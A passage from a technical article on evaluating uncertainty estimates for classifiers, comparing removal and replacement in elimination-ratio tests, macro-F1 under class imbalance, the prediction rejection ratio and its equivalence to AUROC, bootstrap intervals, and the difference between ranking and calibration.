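That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2019 figures. Zhang and colleagues used the same uncertainty score, dataset and type of network, and found that accuracy rose from 0.700 to 0.836 when they removed the most uncertain 40% of reviews. The model must have misclassified about half of the removed reviews, compared with 16% of those that remained, so the uncertainty score was clearly useful for identifying errors.

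The more likely cause is class imbalance combined with macro-F1. He and colleagues describe the Amazon ratings as imbalanced. A model sees few examples of a rare rating and tends to be unsure about them, so removing the most uncertain outputs deletes many reviews with rare ratings, including those the model got right.

In an invented example, a model labels 100 reviews, of which 90 are positive and 10 negative. Its 20 most uncertain outputs include 5 of its 9 errors and 5 of its 6 correct labels for negative reviews.

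| | Before | After removing 20 | After replacing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, labelled positive | 85 | 75 | 89 |
| Positive, labelled negative | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, labelled negative | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Negative, labelled positive | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| F1 for positive reviews | 0.950 | 0.974 | 0.978 |
| F1 for negative reviews | 0.571 | 0.333 | 0.778 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.761 | 0.654 | 0.878 |

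Random order would have put about two errors among the 20, so the ranking is good. Removing the 20 outputs raises accuracy but lowers macro-F1 by more than 0.1. The same four errors remain whether the evaluator removes or replaces the outputs, but there is only one correctly labelled negative review after removal, compared with seven after replacement.

The example also shows that the conversion formula does not work for macro-F1. It gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.654 = 0.723 after replacement, but the true figure is 0.878. Calculating macro-F1 after replacement on the Amazon reviews would require the counts for each rating, which neither paper reports. Without those counts, the explanation by class imbalance remains an inference.

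Several other results support it. The Yelp reviews also have five ratings, but their test set contains equal numbers of each. On that set, the macro-F1 of dropout entropy rose at every step, from 0.562 to 0.629. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*Uncertainty Estimation on Natural Language Processing* (He, 2024), a dissertation, provides better evidence because it scores the same Amazon models with both macro-F1 and micro-F1. For a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, removing the most uncertain 40% of reviews lowered macro-F1 from 0.471 to 0.466 but raised micro-F1 from 0.709 to 0.753. Uncertainty was measured by dropout entropy with metric learning. Both calculations used the same model, uncertainty scores and deleted reviews, so the difference in averaging must explain why the results moved in opposite directions. XLNet, a larger pretrained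 network, showed a similar split.

This tendency also appears outside text. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) examined seven two-category datasets in which the smaller category made up at most a quarter of the items. The benchmark divides the smaller category's share of the accepted items by its share of all items. A ratio of 1 means that elimination removes both categories at the same rate. In the invented example the ratio is 0.5, because negative reviews make up 10% of the original set and 5% of what remains. Of the four methods plotted, the best two and the worst two, two stayed close to 1, while the ratio for the other two kept falling as the share of accepted items shrank.

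*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) created class imbalance in two standard image datasets by removing 50% to 99% of the images in one category. With ordinary training, the models accepted images from the reduced category late, as the class-imbalance explanation predicts. But when the training method strongly protected the privacy of the training data and the category was very rare, models became overconfident about that category and often accepted their wrong answers first. Rare items therefore do not always rank among the most uncertain.

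Macro-F1 does not always fall under removal when categories are unequal, either. MSD3 raised it from 0.435 to 0.550 on the same Amazon reviews, and He and colleagues credit the distinctiveness score with helping on imbalanced data. Their criticism of dropout entropy is also partly right. In the recurrent network with metric learning, dropout entropy gave a micro-F1 of 0.755 after 20% removal and 0.753 after 40%, while MSD1 reached 0.849 at 40%. Between 20% and 40%, then, the dropout entropy ranking did no better than chance, possibly because many reviews received unanimous votes and tied at an entropy of zero. The older scores were weaker on that network, but a fall in macro-F1 was not good evidence of it.

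### Why replacement cannot lower F1

Replacement avoids this problem entirely, as the fraction for a category's F1, 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), makes clear. Replacing a right output leaves it unchanged, and replacing a wrong one affects two categories:

- The correct category gains a hit and loses a miss. The top of its fraction rises by 2 and the bottom by 1, so its F1 rises.
- The category that the model wrongly chose loses a false alarm. The bottom of its fraction falls by 1, so its F1 rises, or stays at 0 if the category has no hits.

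Replacing outputs with the truth cannot lower any category's F1 or the average across categories. Removing outputs can lower both, because deleting a correct output takes away a hit, which subtracts 2 from the top and bottom of the F1 fraction. This lowers any F1 between 0 and 1, and the drop is largest for categories with few hits. In the invented example, removal deleted 10 of 85 hits for positive reviews but 5 of 6 for negative ones. If removal deletes every output that involves a category, its F1 becomes 0/0, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count it as 0 or leave it out of the average.

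Evaluators who need removal scores on categories of unequal size can report more than one average. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, lists micro, macro and weighted versions, the last of which weights each category by its number of true items. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) proposes separate removal curves for precision, the share of a category's labels that are right, and recall, the share of its true items that the model finds. In the invented example, removal improves overall accuracy but cuts recall for the negative reviews from 6/10 to 1/4, a loss that a recall curve would show.

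### Gains relative to the starting score

Both early papers print an "improved ratio" (the gain divided by the starting score) beside each score. He et al. treat this ratio as a measure of how accurate the uncertainty scores are. On 20 Newsgroups at 40% removal, they report a ratio of 22.70% for MSD1 and 20.02% for dropout entropy with metric learning, and count this in favour of MSD. But MSD1 started and finished lower, rising from 0.751 to 0.923 while the older method rose from 0.774 to 0.929.

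A low starting score raises the improved ratio because it makes the divisor smaller and leaves more errors to eliminate. A model that starts at 0.751 can improve by at most 33%, and one that starts at 0.774 by at most 29%. Both methods closed about 69% of the gap between their starting score and a perfect score of 1.

With replacement, the bias can be extreme. Suppose a weak model has an accuracy of 0.5 and uncertainty scores that are unrelated to its errors. Replacing 40% of its outputs raises its accuracy to 0.7 on average, an improved ratio of 40%. The same replacement raises the accuracy of a strong model with a perfect uncertainty ranking from 0.9 to 1.0, an improved ratio of 11%.

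The same bias probably explains one of the 2019 findings. Zhang and colleagues observed larger improvements on datasets with many categories than on the two-category film reviews, and suggested that documents in datasets with many categories more often lie near a boundary between categories. Their best method improved by 20.9% from a starting score of 0.781 on 20 Newsgroups, and by 10.2% from 0.883 on the film reviews. The advantage of having many categories disappears if improvement is measured as the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. That share was 74% on 20 Newsgroups, 77% on the film reviews, and only 51% on the Amazon reviews, which have five categories.

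Some of the printed ratios are also wrong. For dropout entropy on Amazon, He and colleagues give scores of 0.438 before elimination and 0.439 at 20% elimination. They print an improved ratio of 3.15%, but the correct figure is about 0.2%. It is therefore safer to recalculate the ratios from the scores than to rely on the printed ones.

Subtracting the starting score from the final score avoids the small divisor but still favours weaker models under replacement. Zhang and colleagues include a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose score on 20 Newsgroups rises from 0.637 to 0.689 when the most uncertain 40% of outputs are removed. With another method, which uses the variance of the network's last layer to measure uncertainty, the score rises from 0.760 to 0.840. This method gains more from removal, 0.080 against 0.052, but the Gaussian process gains more if the same outputs are replaced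 with the truth, 0.176 against 0.144. Replacing a random 40% would already give the Gaussian process a gain of 0.145, because it makes so many errors, and the other method 0.096. The Gaussian process therefore beats random order by 0.031 and the other method by 0.048, so a fair comparison between models has to account for random and perfect order.

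## Why gains are averaged over a range of ratios

An elimination-ratio test gives a gain at each ratio, but someone choosing between two uncertainty scores usually wants one number for each score. They can pick a single ratio or average the gains over several. In the first example of ten documents, with errors at positions 1, 2, 4 and 7, the gains at ratios of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.22.

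The average gain over a range of ratios is the gain a reviewer can expect if each ratio is equally likely to match the time available, so it suits comparisons made before anyone knows what share of outputs will be reviewed, such as published benchmarks. *PredictaBoard* (2025) tests how well separate predictors anticipate a language model's mistakes. Its readers may tolerate different numbers of errors. It reports the share of questions a system can accept while keeping the error rate among them below 5%, 10% or 20%. It also suggests the area under the whole removal curve as a single summary.

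A manager who knows that the reviewer will check exactly 100 of 1,000 documents can plan using the gain at 10% instead of an average. The gains at nearby ratios are still useful, because the result at a single ratio can be misleading about which method is better.

### When the better method depends on the ratio

The results of He and colleagues for XLNet on the Amazon reviews are an example. MSD2-b combines mix-up with the distinctiveness score, and MSD3 adds self-ensembling. The scores below are macro-F1 after removal, and the gains are calculated from them.

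| Elimination ratio | MSD2-b score | MSD3 score | MSD2-b gain | MSD3 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.424 | 0.417 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.451 | 0.447 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 20% | 0.470 | 0.467 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| 30% | 0.486 | 0.487 | 0.062 | 0.070 |
| 40% | 0.501 | 0.509 | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| Average, 10% to 40% | 0.4770 | 0.4775 | 0.053 | 0.061 |

MSD2-b scores higher at elimination ratios of 10% and 20%, and MSD3 scores higher at 30% and 40%. A test at a single ratio would therefore favor whichever method does better at that ratio, even though their average scores are almost identical.

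MSD3 gains more at every ratio, and its score trails at first only because it starts lower. Someone choosing a complete system would compare the scores, while someone studying the uncertainty estimates would compare the gains. Both comparisons are confounded here, because removal can change macro-F1 by changing the mix of ratings.

Which method gains more can also depend on the ratio. Zhang and colleagues tested last-layer variance and a plain dropout method on the Amazon reviews, and both started at an accuracy of 0.700. With 10% of the reviews removed, last-layer variance was ahead (0.738 to 0.735). The two methods tied at 20%, and dropout was ahead at 30% (0.800 to 0.784) and 40% (0.831 to 0.801).

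The early lead of 0.003 could easily be chance, because about 49,000 reviews remained after 10% removal, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.002. The lead of 0.030 at 40% is about ten times its standard error, even if we treat the two methods' mistakes as independent.

If both leads are real, the choice depends on how often each budget occurs. Suppose reviewers can check 10% of the reviews on busy days and 40% on quiet days. After conversion to replacement scores, last-layer variance leads dropout by 0.0027 on busy days and trails it by 0.018 on quiet days. Dropout then gives higher average accuracy if more than about 13% of days are quiet. An evaluator who knows the likely budgets can weight each ratio by how often it occurs instead of treating them equally.

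### Why one ratio is noisy

Methods can differ only slightly when the ratio is small. *ALARM* (2025), a system that uses language models to look for unusual events in home videos, compared a combined uncertainty score with its three components at ratios from 5% to 40%. At 5% and 10%, all four had very similar accuracies, which the paper attributes to the small number of rejected videos.

Overlap between the lists makes the problem worse. Suppose two methods each choose 100 of the 1,000 documents, and 80 documents are on both lists. Any difference in gain then comes from the other 20 documents on each list. If one method finds 12 errors among its 20 and the other finds 9, the accuracies differ by 0.003, and a slightly different test set might reverse the result.

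*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), which tests classifiers in several languages, reports results at rejection ratios of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15%, with averages and standard deviations over five folds (different splits of the data). In one language, at the 15% ratio, 44.9% of the predictions rejected by the best method were wrong, compared with 43.6% for the next best, with standard deviations across folds of 9.5 and 9.9 percentage points. Both methods' results may rise and fall together across folds, so the methods should be compared within each fold, but a single split would be weak evidence for a gap of 1.3 points.

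Larger ratios include more outputs, but they can hide differences between methods among the outputs ranked most uncertain. Once two methods have caught nearly all the errors, their gains are nearly equal, even if one caught most of them at a much smaller ratio. Averaging over a range of ratios includes the differences at both small and large ratios, although it does not remove all the noise.

### The range is also a choice

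Averaging replaces the choice of a ratio with the choice of a range, which can matter just as much. For example, lists B and C each contain ten outputs, four of them wrong. The errors are at positions 1, 2, 7 and 8 in list B and at positions 3, 4, 5 and 6 in list C. In both lists, 16 of the 24 pairs of a wrong and a right output are in the correct order, so both have an AUROC of 0.667.

| Elimination ratio | Gain, list B | Gain, list C | Gain, random order |
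|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Average, 10% to 50% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Average, 10% to 100% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Averaged over ratios up to 50%, the gain is 0.18 for list B and 0.12 for list C, which is no better than random order. Over the full range, both lists average 0.26 and beat random order. A reviewer who could never check more than half the outputs would prefer list B, while one who might check anywhere from 10% to 100% of them would have no reason to prefer either.

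An evaluator can favour a method by choosing the range of ratios after seeing the curves. It is safer to set the range beforehand, based on the budgets reviewers might plausibly have, and to publish the whole curve with the average.

### The prediction rejection ratio

An average gain still depends on how many errors the model makes. The usual correction is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which Malinin and Gales define by two areas on the plot. The first is the area between the uncertainty curve and the random line, and the second is the area between the perfect-order curve and the random line. The PRR is the first divided by the second. With equally spaced ratios, averages can stand in for the areas:

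PRR = (average gain − average gain in random order) / (average gain in perfect order − average gain in random order)

A PRR of 1 means the scores match perfect order, 0 means they do no better than chance, and a negative value means they do worse. For the first ten-document example, the averages from 10% to 50% are 0.22 for the uncertainty scores, 0.12 for random order and 0.28 for perfect order, so the PRR is 0.10/0.16, or 0.625.

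The 20 Newsgroups results of Zhang and colleagues show why the correction matters. The table below converts their scores for four methods from removal to replacement and averages the gains over elimination ratios of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. All its figures are calculated from their micro-F1 scores, which equal accuracy here.

| Method | Average gain | Random order | Perfect order | PRR, 10% to 40% |
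|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout entropy with metric learning | 0.135 | 0.055 | 0.185 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian process | 0.117 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.18 |
| Last-layer variance | 0.104 | 0.060 | 0.195 | 0.32 |
| Distance from training data | 0.063 | 0.055 | 0.185 | 0.06 |

Replacing outputs in random order would give a gain of 0.055, and the distance method's gain is 0.063, so its ranking adds almost nothing. Its raw gain is still nearly half that of dropout entropy with metric learning, which makes the ranking look better than it is. The Gaussian process again has a larger raw gain than last-layer variance but a lower PRR.

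The calculation divides one average by another rather than averaging the normalised values at each ratio. For dropout entropy with metric learning, those values are 0.62 at 10%, 0.50 at 20%, 0.63 at 30% and 0.74 at 40%. The lowest value is near the model's error rate of 22%. To match a perfect ordering at a ratio equal to the error rate, the eliminated group must contain every error and no right answers. At larger ratios, the group has room for every error and some right answers.

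The PRR also becomes unstable when perfect order is barely better than random order, because the divisor is then close to zero. If every output is right or every output is wrong, the divisor is zero and the PRR is undefined.

### The link to AUROC

For outputs that are simply right or wrong, a PRR calculated by replacement over the full range is AUROC on a different scale:

PRR = 2 × AUROC − 1

Swapping a right output with a wrong one directly below it in the sorted list lets the evaluator reach the error one place earlier. This raises the gain by 1/n at one ratio and leaves it unchanged at the others, so the average over all n ratios rises by 1/n². The swap also puts exactly one more pair of a wrong and a right output in the correct order.

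Every such swap changes the average gain by the same amount, wherever it occurs in the list, so the average gain, and with it the PRR, rises linearly with the number of correctly ordered pairs. AUROC is that number divided by the total number of pairs, so PRR is also a linear function of AUROC. On average, random order has an AUROC of 0.5 and a PRR of 0, while perfect order has an AUROC of 1 and a PRR of 1. Therefore, PRR = 2 × AUROC − 1.

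In the first ten-document example, the average gain over all ten ratios is 0.30, compared with 0.22 for random order and 0.34 for perfect order. The PRR is therefore (0.30 − 0.22)/(0.34 − 0.22), or 0.667. The AUROC is 20/24, or 0.833, so the PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1. The same is true of lists B and C, which both have an AUROC of 0.667 and a full-range PRR of 0.333.

Under these conditions, reporting both measures adds no information. Hayes and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.863 from a separately trained predictor, which corresponds to a PRR of 0.726, and an AUROC of 0.610 from stated confidence, which corresponds to a PRR of 0.220. A PRR of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.75 describe the same ranking, although the PRR may look mediocre by comparison.

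Malinin and Gales describe the PRR as independent of classification performance, so that researchers can compare models with different error rates. The identity shows that this is true over the full range in the same sense as for AUROC, because changing the proportion of errors need not change how often a wrong output ranks above a right one. It is no longer true when the evaluator uses only part of the range.

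Suppose a method gives the same high uncertainty score to 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, and the same low score to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.80 whatever the model's error rate, so its full-range PRR is always 0.60. If the model is wrong on 10% of outputs, about 31% of the outputs with the high score are wrong. Replacing the most uncertain 10% of outputs gives a gain of 0.031. The normalised value is (0.031 − 0.010) / (0.100 − 0.010), or 0.23.

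If the model is wrong on 40% of outputs, about 73% of those with the high score are wrong, and the normalised value at the same ratio is 0.55. The method separates right from wrong equally well in both cases, but the more accurate model has a much lower value at 10%. A capped PRR is therefore safest for comparing uncertainty scores on the same model's outputs.

### How averaging separates replacement from removal

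At a single ratio r, replacement and removal give the same normalised value. By the conversion formula, the gap between a method's score and the random-order score is 1 − r times as large under replacement as under removal. The divisor changes by the same factor, so the factor cancels. At 30% in the first example, replacement gives 0.08/0.18 and removal gives 0.114/0.257, both about 0.44.

The two calculations give different results when the evaluator averages before dividing. Replacement multiplies the difference at each ratio r by 1 − r, so the weight falls as the ratio rises, reaching 0.1 at 90%. Removal gives every ratio the same weight, as the three ten-output lists show.

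| Positions of the errors | Replacement, 10% to 50% | Removal, 10% to 50% | Replacement, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 (list B) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 (list C) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

List C does worse than random order at low ratios and better at high ones. With replacement, the two effects cancel exactly. With removal, the later improvement counts for more, so the list appears slightly better than chance. All nine figures are PRRs, so a PRR is hard to interpret without its range and method of calculation.

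The difference is largest near 100%, where the removal score depends on only a few outputs. At 100%, no outputs are left to score, so the evaluator has to adopt a convention. *PredictaBoard* sets the accuracy to 1.

### Ranges in current use

Evaluators differ on both the range of ratios and the calculation. In *CUSP*, Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) measure the uncertainty of several vision-language models answering together. They average the accuracy of the retained answers over the full range of ratios, which gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). Groups of three small models had an average AUARC of 0.889 with the paper's collective uncertainty score.

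AUARC does not subtract the area that a random ordering would give, so a system that is right 88.9% of the time would have an AUARC of about 0.889 even if its uncertainty scores were useless. Yu and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.764 for the same groups, so their scores did rank errors better than chance. *PredictaBoard* uses the same area to rate a language model and its error predictor as a pair, so it makes sense there to reward accuracy as well as ranking.

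Another approach varies a threshold on the uncertainty score. Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2025), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that they average over thresholds because the remaining error depends strongly on the threshold. They divide each uncertainty score by the largest one, discard predictions whose scaled score exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1, and calculate the area under the curve of error reduction.

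This area depends on the values of the scores as well as their order, because the horizontal axis shows thresholds rather than shares of outputs. If one molecule's uncertainty score were ten times as high as any other, every threshold between 0.1 and 1 would discard that molecule alone, and nine tenths of the area would measure the effect of discarding one prediction. Averaging over elimination ratios avoids this because it uses only the order of the scores.

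Vashurin and colleagues use the PRR as the main measure for whole answers in the LM-Polygraph benchmark. They calculate its curves by removing outputs whose uncertainty is above a threshold and averaging the quality of the rest, and they state no maximum ratio with the formula. They prefer the PRR to rank correlation, which does not show how much performance improves. For answers with graded quality, they also prefer it to AUROC, which needs a cut-off between right and wrong that papers have chosen arbitrarily.

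*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) gives a reason to cap the range, citing a report by Vazhentsev and colleagues (2025) that including ratios above 50% produces artefacts. The paper suggests that the artefacts may be related to the errors it studies in automatic judgments of correctness, but leaves the question to future work. If the evaluator removes uncertain outputs instead of replacing them, another plausible cause is the small number of outputs left. Replacement reduces that problem without a cap, but the average still includes ratios that few reviewers will reach.

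| Work | Ratios | Calculation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, He and colleagues | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | Removal | Score at each ratio |
| *To Predict or Not to Predict?* | 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% | Removal | Change in macro-F1 at each ratio |
| *ALARM* | 5% to 40% | Removal | Curves of accuracy and recall |
| Yu and colleagues | Full range | Removal | AUARC |
| Malinin and Gales, Haas and Hüllermeier | Full range | Replacement | PRR |
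| Vashurin and colleagues | No maximum stated with the formula | Removal | PRR |

For testing how well uncertainty estimates guide human review, the most relevant measure is the gain from replacement, averaged over a range of realistic review budgets. A full-range PRR or an AUROC is a useful second figure because neither depends on the evaluator's choice of range.

### Neighbouring ratios are not independent evidence

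A method's gains at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% are related, because the outputs replaced at each ratio include all those replaced at the lower ratios. Winning at all four is therefore weaker evidence than winning four separate tests. If the test set happens to contain an error that one method ranks first, that error adds to the method's gain at every ratio.

The size of this effect is easiest to calculate when the uncertainty scores are unrelated to the errors. For two ratios r < s, the correlation between the gains is then the square root of r(1 − s) / (s(1 − r)). This gives 0.67 for ratios of 10% and 20%, 0.80 for 30% and 40%, and still 0.41 for 10% and 40%.

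For 1,000 documents with 200 errors, the average gain over the four ratios has a standard deviation of about 0.0045. Treating the four gains as independent would give 0.0026, which is far too low. Averaging over more ratios does not reduce the standard deviation, which is about 0.0047 with 31 ratios (every 1% from 10% to 40%). The average becomes more precise when the test set contains more documents.

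The error in a full-range PRR is twice the error in AUROC because of the factor of 2 in the formula. With 200 wrong outputs, 800 right ones and an AUROC of 0.8, the standard error of AUROC is about 0.02 by a standard approximation. The PRR of 0.60 then has a standard error of about 0.04 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.68.

### Estimating the error by resampling

For other ranges and scores, the evaluator can estimate the error with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new test sets from the existing one. The units to draw are the test items, since the ratios are only different views of the same items. To compare two uncertainty scores on one model's outputs:

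1. Draw n items at random from the n test items, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep each item's output, correct answer and both uncertainty scores together.
3. Sort the drawn items by the first uncertainty score and calculate the average gain or PRR over the chosen range. Recalculate random order and perfect order as well, because the number of errors will have changed.
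4. Do the same with the second uncertainty score on the same drawn items, and record the difference between the two results.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate 95% interval.

A draw with many easy errors helps both methods. When both are evaluated on the same items, taking the difference within each draw removes much of this shared variation. Comparing two separate intervals can hide a real difference, since the intervals may overlap even when one method does better in almost every draw.

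The first ten-document example shows how much the PRR can vary on a small test set. Its PRR from 10% to 50% is 0.625. One possible draw contains the original positions 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which puts all four errors first and gives a PRR of 1. Another contains positions 1, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10, which gives an average gain of 0.14 and a PRR of 0.125. Both draws contain four errors, so their PRRs differ only because the errors fall at different places in the list.

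If a benchmark asks ten questions about each of 100 articles, one difficult article may cause several errors. The evaluator should then draw whole articles with all their questions, because drawing questions separately would make the interval too narrow. PRR is undefined for a draw with no errors, and if this happens often, the test set contains too few errors for a useful comparison.

The bootstrap holds the trained model fixed, so it does not measure how retraining would change the results. Measuring that requires several training runs, or cross-validation, in which the evaluator trains and tests on different splits of the data. A claim that one method is generally better also needs more than one dataset.

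Haas and Hüllermeier compared six uncertainty measures on 23 datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation. They first tested for any difference in PRR among the measures, then compared pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons. For total uncertainty, they found no significant differences. When they pooled results for all the types of uncertainty they studied, the measures still did not differ significantly in detecting plain misclassifications. For mean absolute error, the measures that account for distance between categories did significantly better than the others.

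## What the test shows about calibration

Averaging and resampling make an elimination-ratio result more precise, but it is still a result about order. It measures whether a model is less sure of its wrong outputs than of its right ones, and not whether outputs given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The argument for this runs in four steps:

1. The gain at every ratio depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, because the evaluator uses the scores only to sort the outputs.
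2. Any strictly increasing change to the scores keeps that order. (A change is strictly increasing if an output that scored higher than another before the change still scores higher afterwards.)
3. Such a change can turn calibrated confidences into badly miscalibrated ones.
4. Calibrated and badly miscalibrated confidences can therefore get the same result, so the result cannot establish calibration.

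Rescaling a model's confidences can make them almost arbitrarily miscalibrated without changing the test results. Suppose a model is right on 95% of its outputs and its confidences are calibrated. Dividing every confidence by 1,000 leaves the outputs in the same order, so the gains, PRR and AUROC stay the same. But the average confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.00095, while accuracy stays at 0.95.

### Two counterexamples

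A model can be calibrated without being able to rank its outputs by how likely they are to be right, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. An example with ten outputs, six of them right, is enough to show both.

In the first case, the model gives each of its ten outputs a confidence of 0.6. Six are right, so the confidences are calibrated. But the outputs all tie, so the replacement curve is the random-order line.

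In the second case, the confidences run from 0.99 down to 0.90 in steps of 0.01, and the four wrong outputs have the four lowest. This ranking gives the best possible elimination-ratio result, even though the average confidence is 0.945 and the accuracy is 0.6.

| | All at 0.6 | 0.99 down to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at a ratio of 40% | 0.16 on average | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Full-range PRR | 0 | 1 |
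| Average confidence | 0.6 | 0.945 |
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected calibration error, ten bins | 0 | 0.345 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.336 |

The formula for expected calibration error is:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (outputs in the bin / all outputs) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

With ten bins of equal width, all the outputs in the second case fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1, so the error is |0.6 − 0.945|, or 0.345. With fifteen bins, the four wrong outputs fall into one bin and the six right ones into another, and the error rises to 0.4 × 0.915 + 0.6 × 0.035, or 0.387. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version of the measure that needs no bins.

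The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a right output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. In the first case it is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Some papers sum the squared errors for every option instead of only the chosen one, so their scores range from 0 to 2.

The Brier score responds to both calibration and ranking, so a single value cannot show which of the two is at fault. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains reasoning models to know when to withhold an answer, therefore splits it into three parts with a formula from 1973:

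Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Here reliability is the mean squared gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which doesn't depend on the confidences and is 0.24 in both cases. For the constant confidence, reliability and resolution are both 0. For the perfect ranking, if each distinct confidence counts as its own level, reliability is 0.336 and resolution is 0.24.

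The model with the perfect ranking has the worse Brier score, but changing its six highest confidences to 1 and its four lowest to 0 would reduce that score to 0. Changing the other model's constant confidence to a different value cannot reduce its score below 0.24, because a single value does not distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones.

### Fitting a calibration map to the results

A defender of the test can reply that, besides ranking outputs, it yields the observed accuracy in each band of uncertainty, which anyone can use to build calibrated confidences. For example, in Zhang and colleagues' results on 20 Newsgroups, the best method had an accuracy of 0.781 on all documents and 0.835 after they removed the most uncertain 10%. Correct answers in the remaining 90% therefore made up 0.9 × 0.835, or 75.15%, of all documents. Subtracting this from 78.1% leaves 2.95% of all documents as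 correct answers in the removed tenth, an accuracy of about 30%. The same subtraction gives the accuracy of the other bands.

| Band of the sorted list | Accuracy in the band |
|---|---|
| Most uncertain 10% | about 30% |
| 10% to 20% | about 49% |
| 20% to 30% | about 60% |
| 30% to 40% | about 76% |
| Least uncertain 60% | about 94% |

This table is a simple calibration map. If a new document's entropy falls in the first band, the system can report 30% confidence. The entropies are not probabilities, so the map gives the user a confidence estimate that the model did not supply.

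The reply is correct about what the results make possible, but the map replaces the classifier's stated confidence values without testing them. Suppose the classifier had stated 90% confidence for every document in the most uncertain band and higher confidence for the rest. The elimination-ratio result and the map would be the same. Finding that the classifier was overconfident by 60 percentage points requires comparing its stated 90% with the observed accuracy of 30%. That comparison is a calibration test, and it uses the confidence values that elimination-ratio evaluation ignores.

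The evaluator also has to test the map on separate labelled data, because it matches the data used to build it by construction. In the second counterexample, a map that turns every confidence above 0.935 into 1 and every lower one into 0 has no calibration error on the ten outputs, but ten outputs are poor evidence that it will hold for the next hundred. If the documents change, the evaluator has to test the map again.

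A good elimination-ratio result is useful when choosing between models because it is evidence that a model ranks its outputs well, which is harder to fix later than poor calibration. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a framework for diagnosing classifiers' probabilities, calls calibration the "fixable part" of the problem and discrimination the hard part. Given enough labelled data, a developer can recalibrate a model that ranks well, but recalibration adds little to a model that ranks badly.

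The framework supports this with a proposition that a recalibration map cannot raise AUROC unless it reverses the order of two scores. This is true of strictly increasing maps, but a map that merges neighbouring scores into a tie can raise AUROC when a tied pair counts as half. In the earlier four-output example, outputs B and C were in the wrong order and the AUROC was 0.75. Giving B and C the same score raises it to 3.5/4, or 0.875.

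### When recalibration changes the order

Temperature scaling is the most common recalibration method for neural networks. A classifier computes a raw number for each category, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T, before the conversion. A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the categories, which lowers the classifier's confidence. Temperature scaling never changes which category is the most probable.

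With two categories, temperature scaling never changes the order of the outputs. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, a single temperature cut the expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but the curve of error against the share of items decided automatically did not change. Across the six models, the error rate was 0.074 to 0.135 lower when each model decided only the half of the items it was surest of than when it decided a random half. These gains followed the quality of the ranking, not the calibration error. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 0.136 to 0.044, and no choice of temperature could have changed either figure.

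With three or more categories, temperature scaling can reorder outputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with two inputs and three categories.

| | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second input | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has two categories that score moderately below the leading one, while the second has one just below the leader and one far below. Raising the temperature increases the probability of the second input's lowest-scoring category, but it increases the probability of the first input's two trailing categories more, so the first input loses more confidence. A reviewer with time for one item would therefore check the second input before scaling and the first input after it. Recalibration can thus change an elimination-ratio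 result, for better or worse, although according to the paper it should affect very few inputs in practice.

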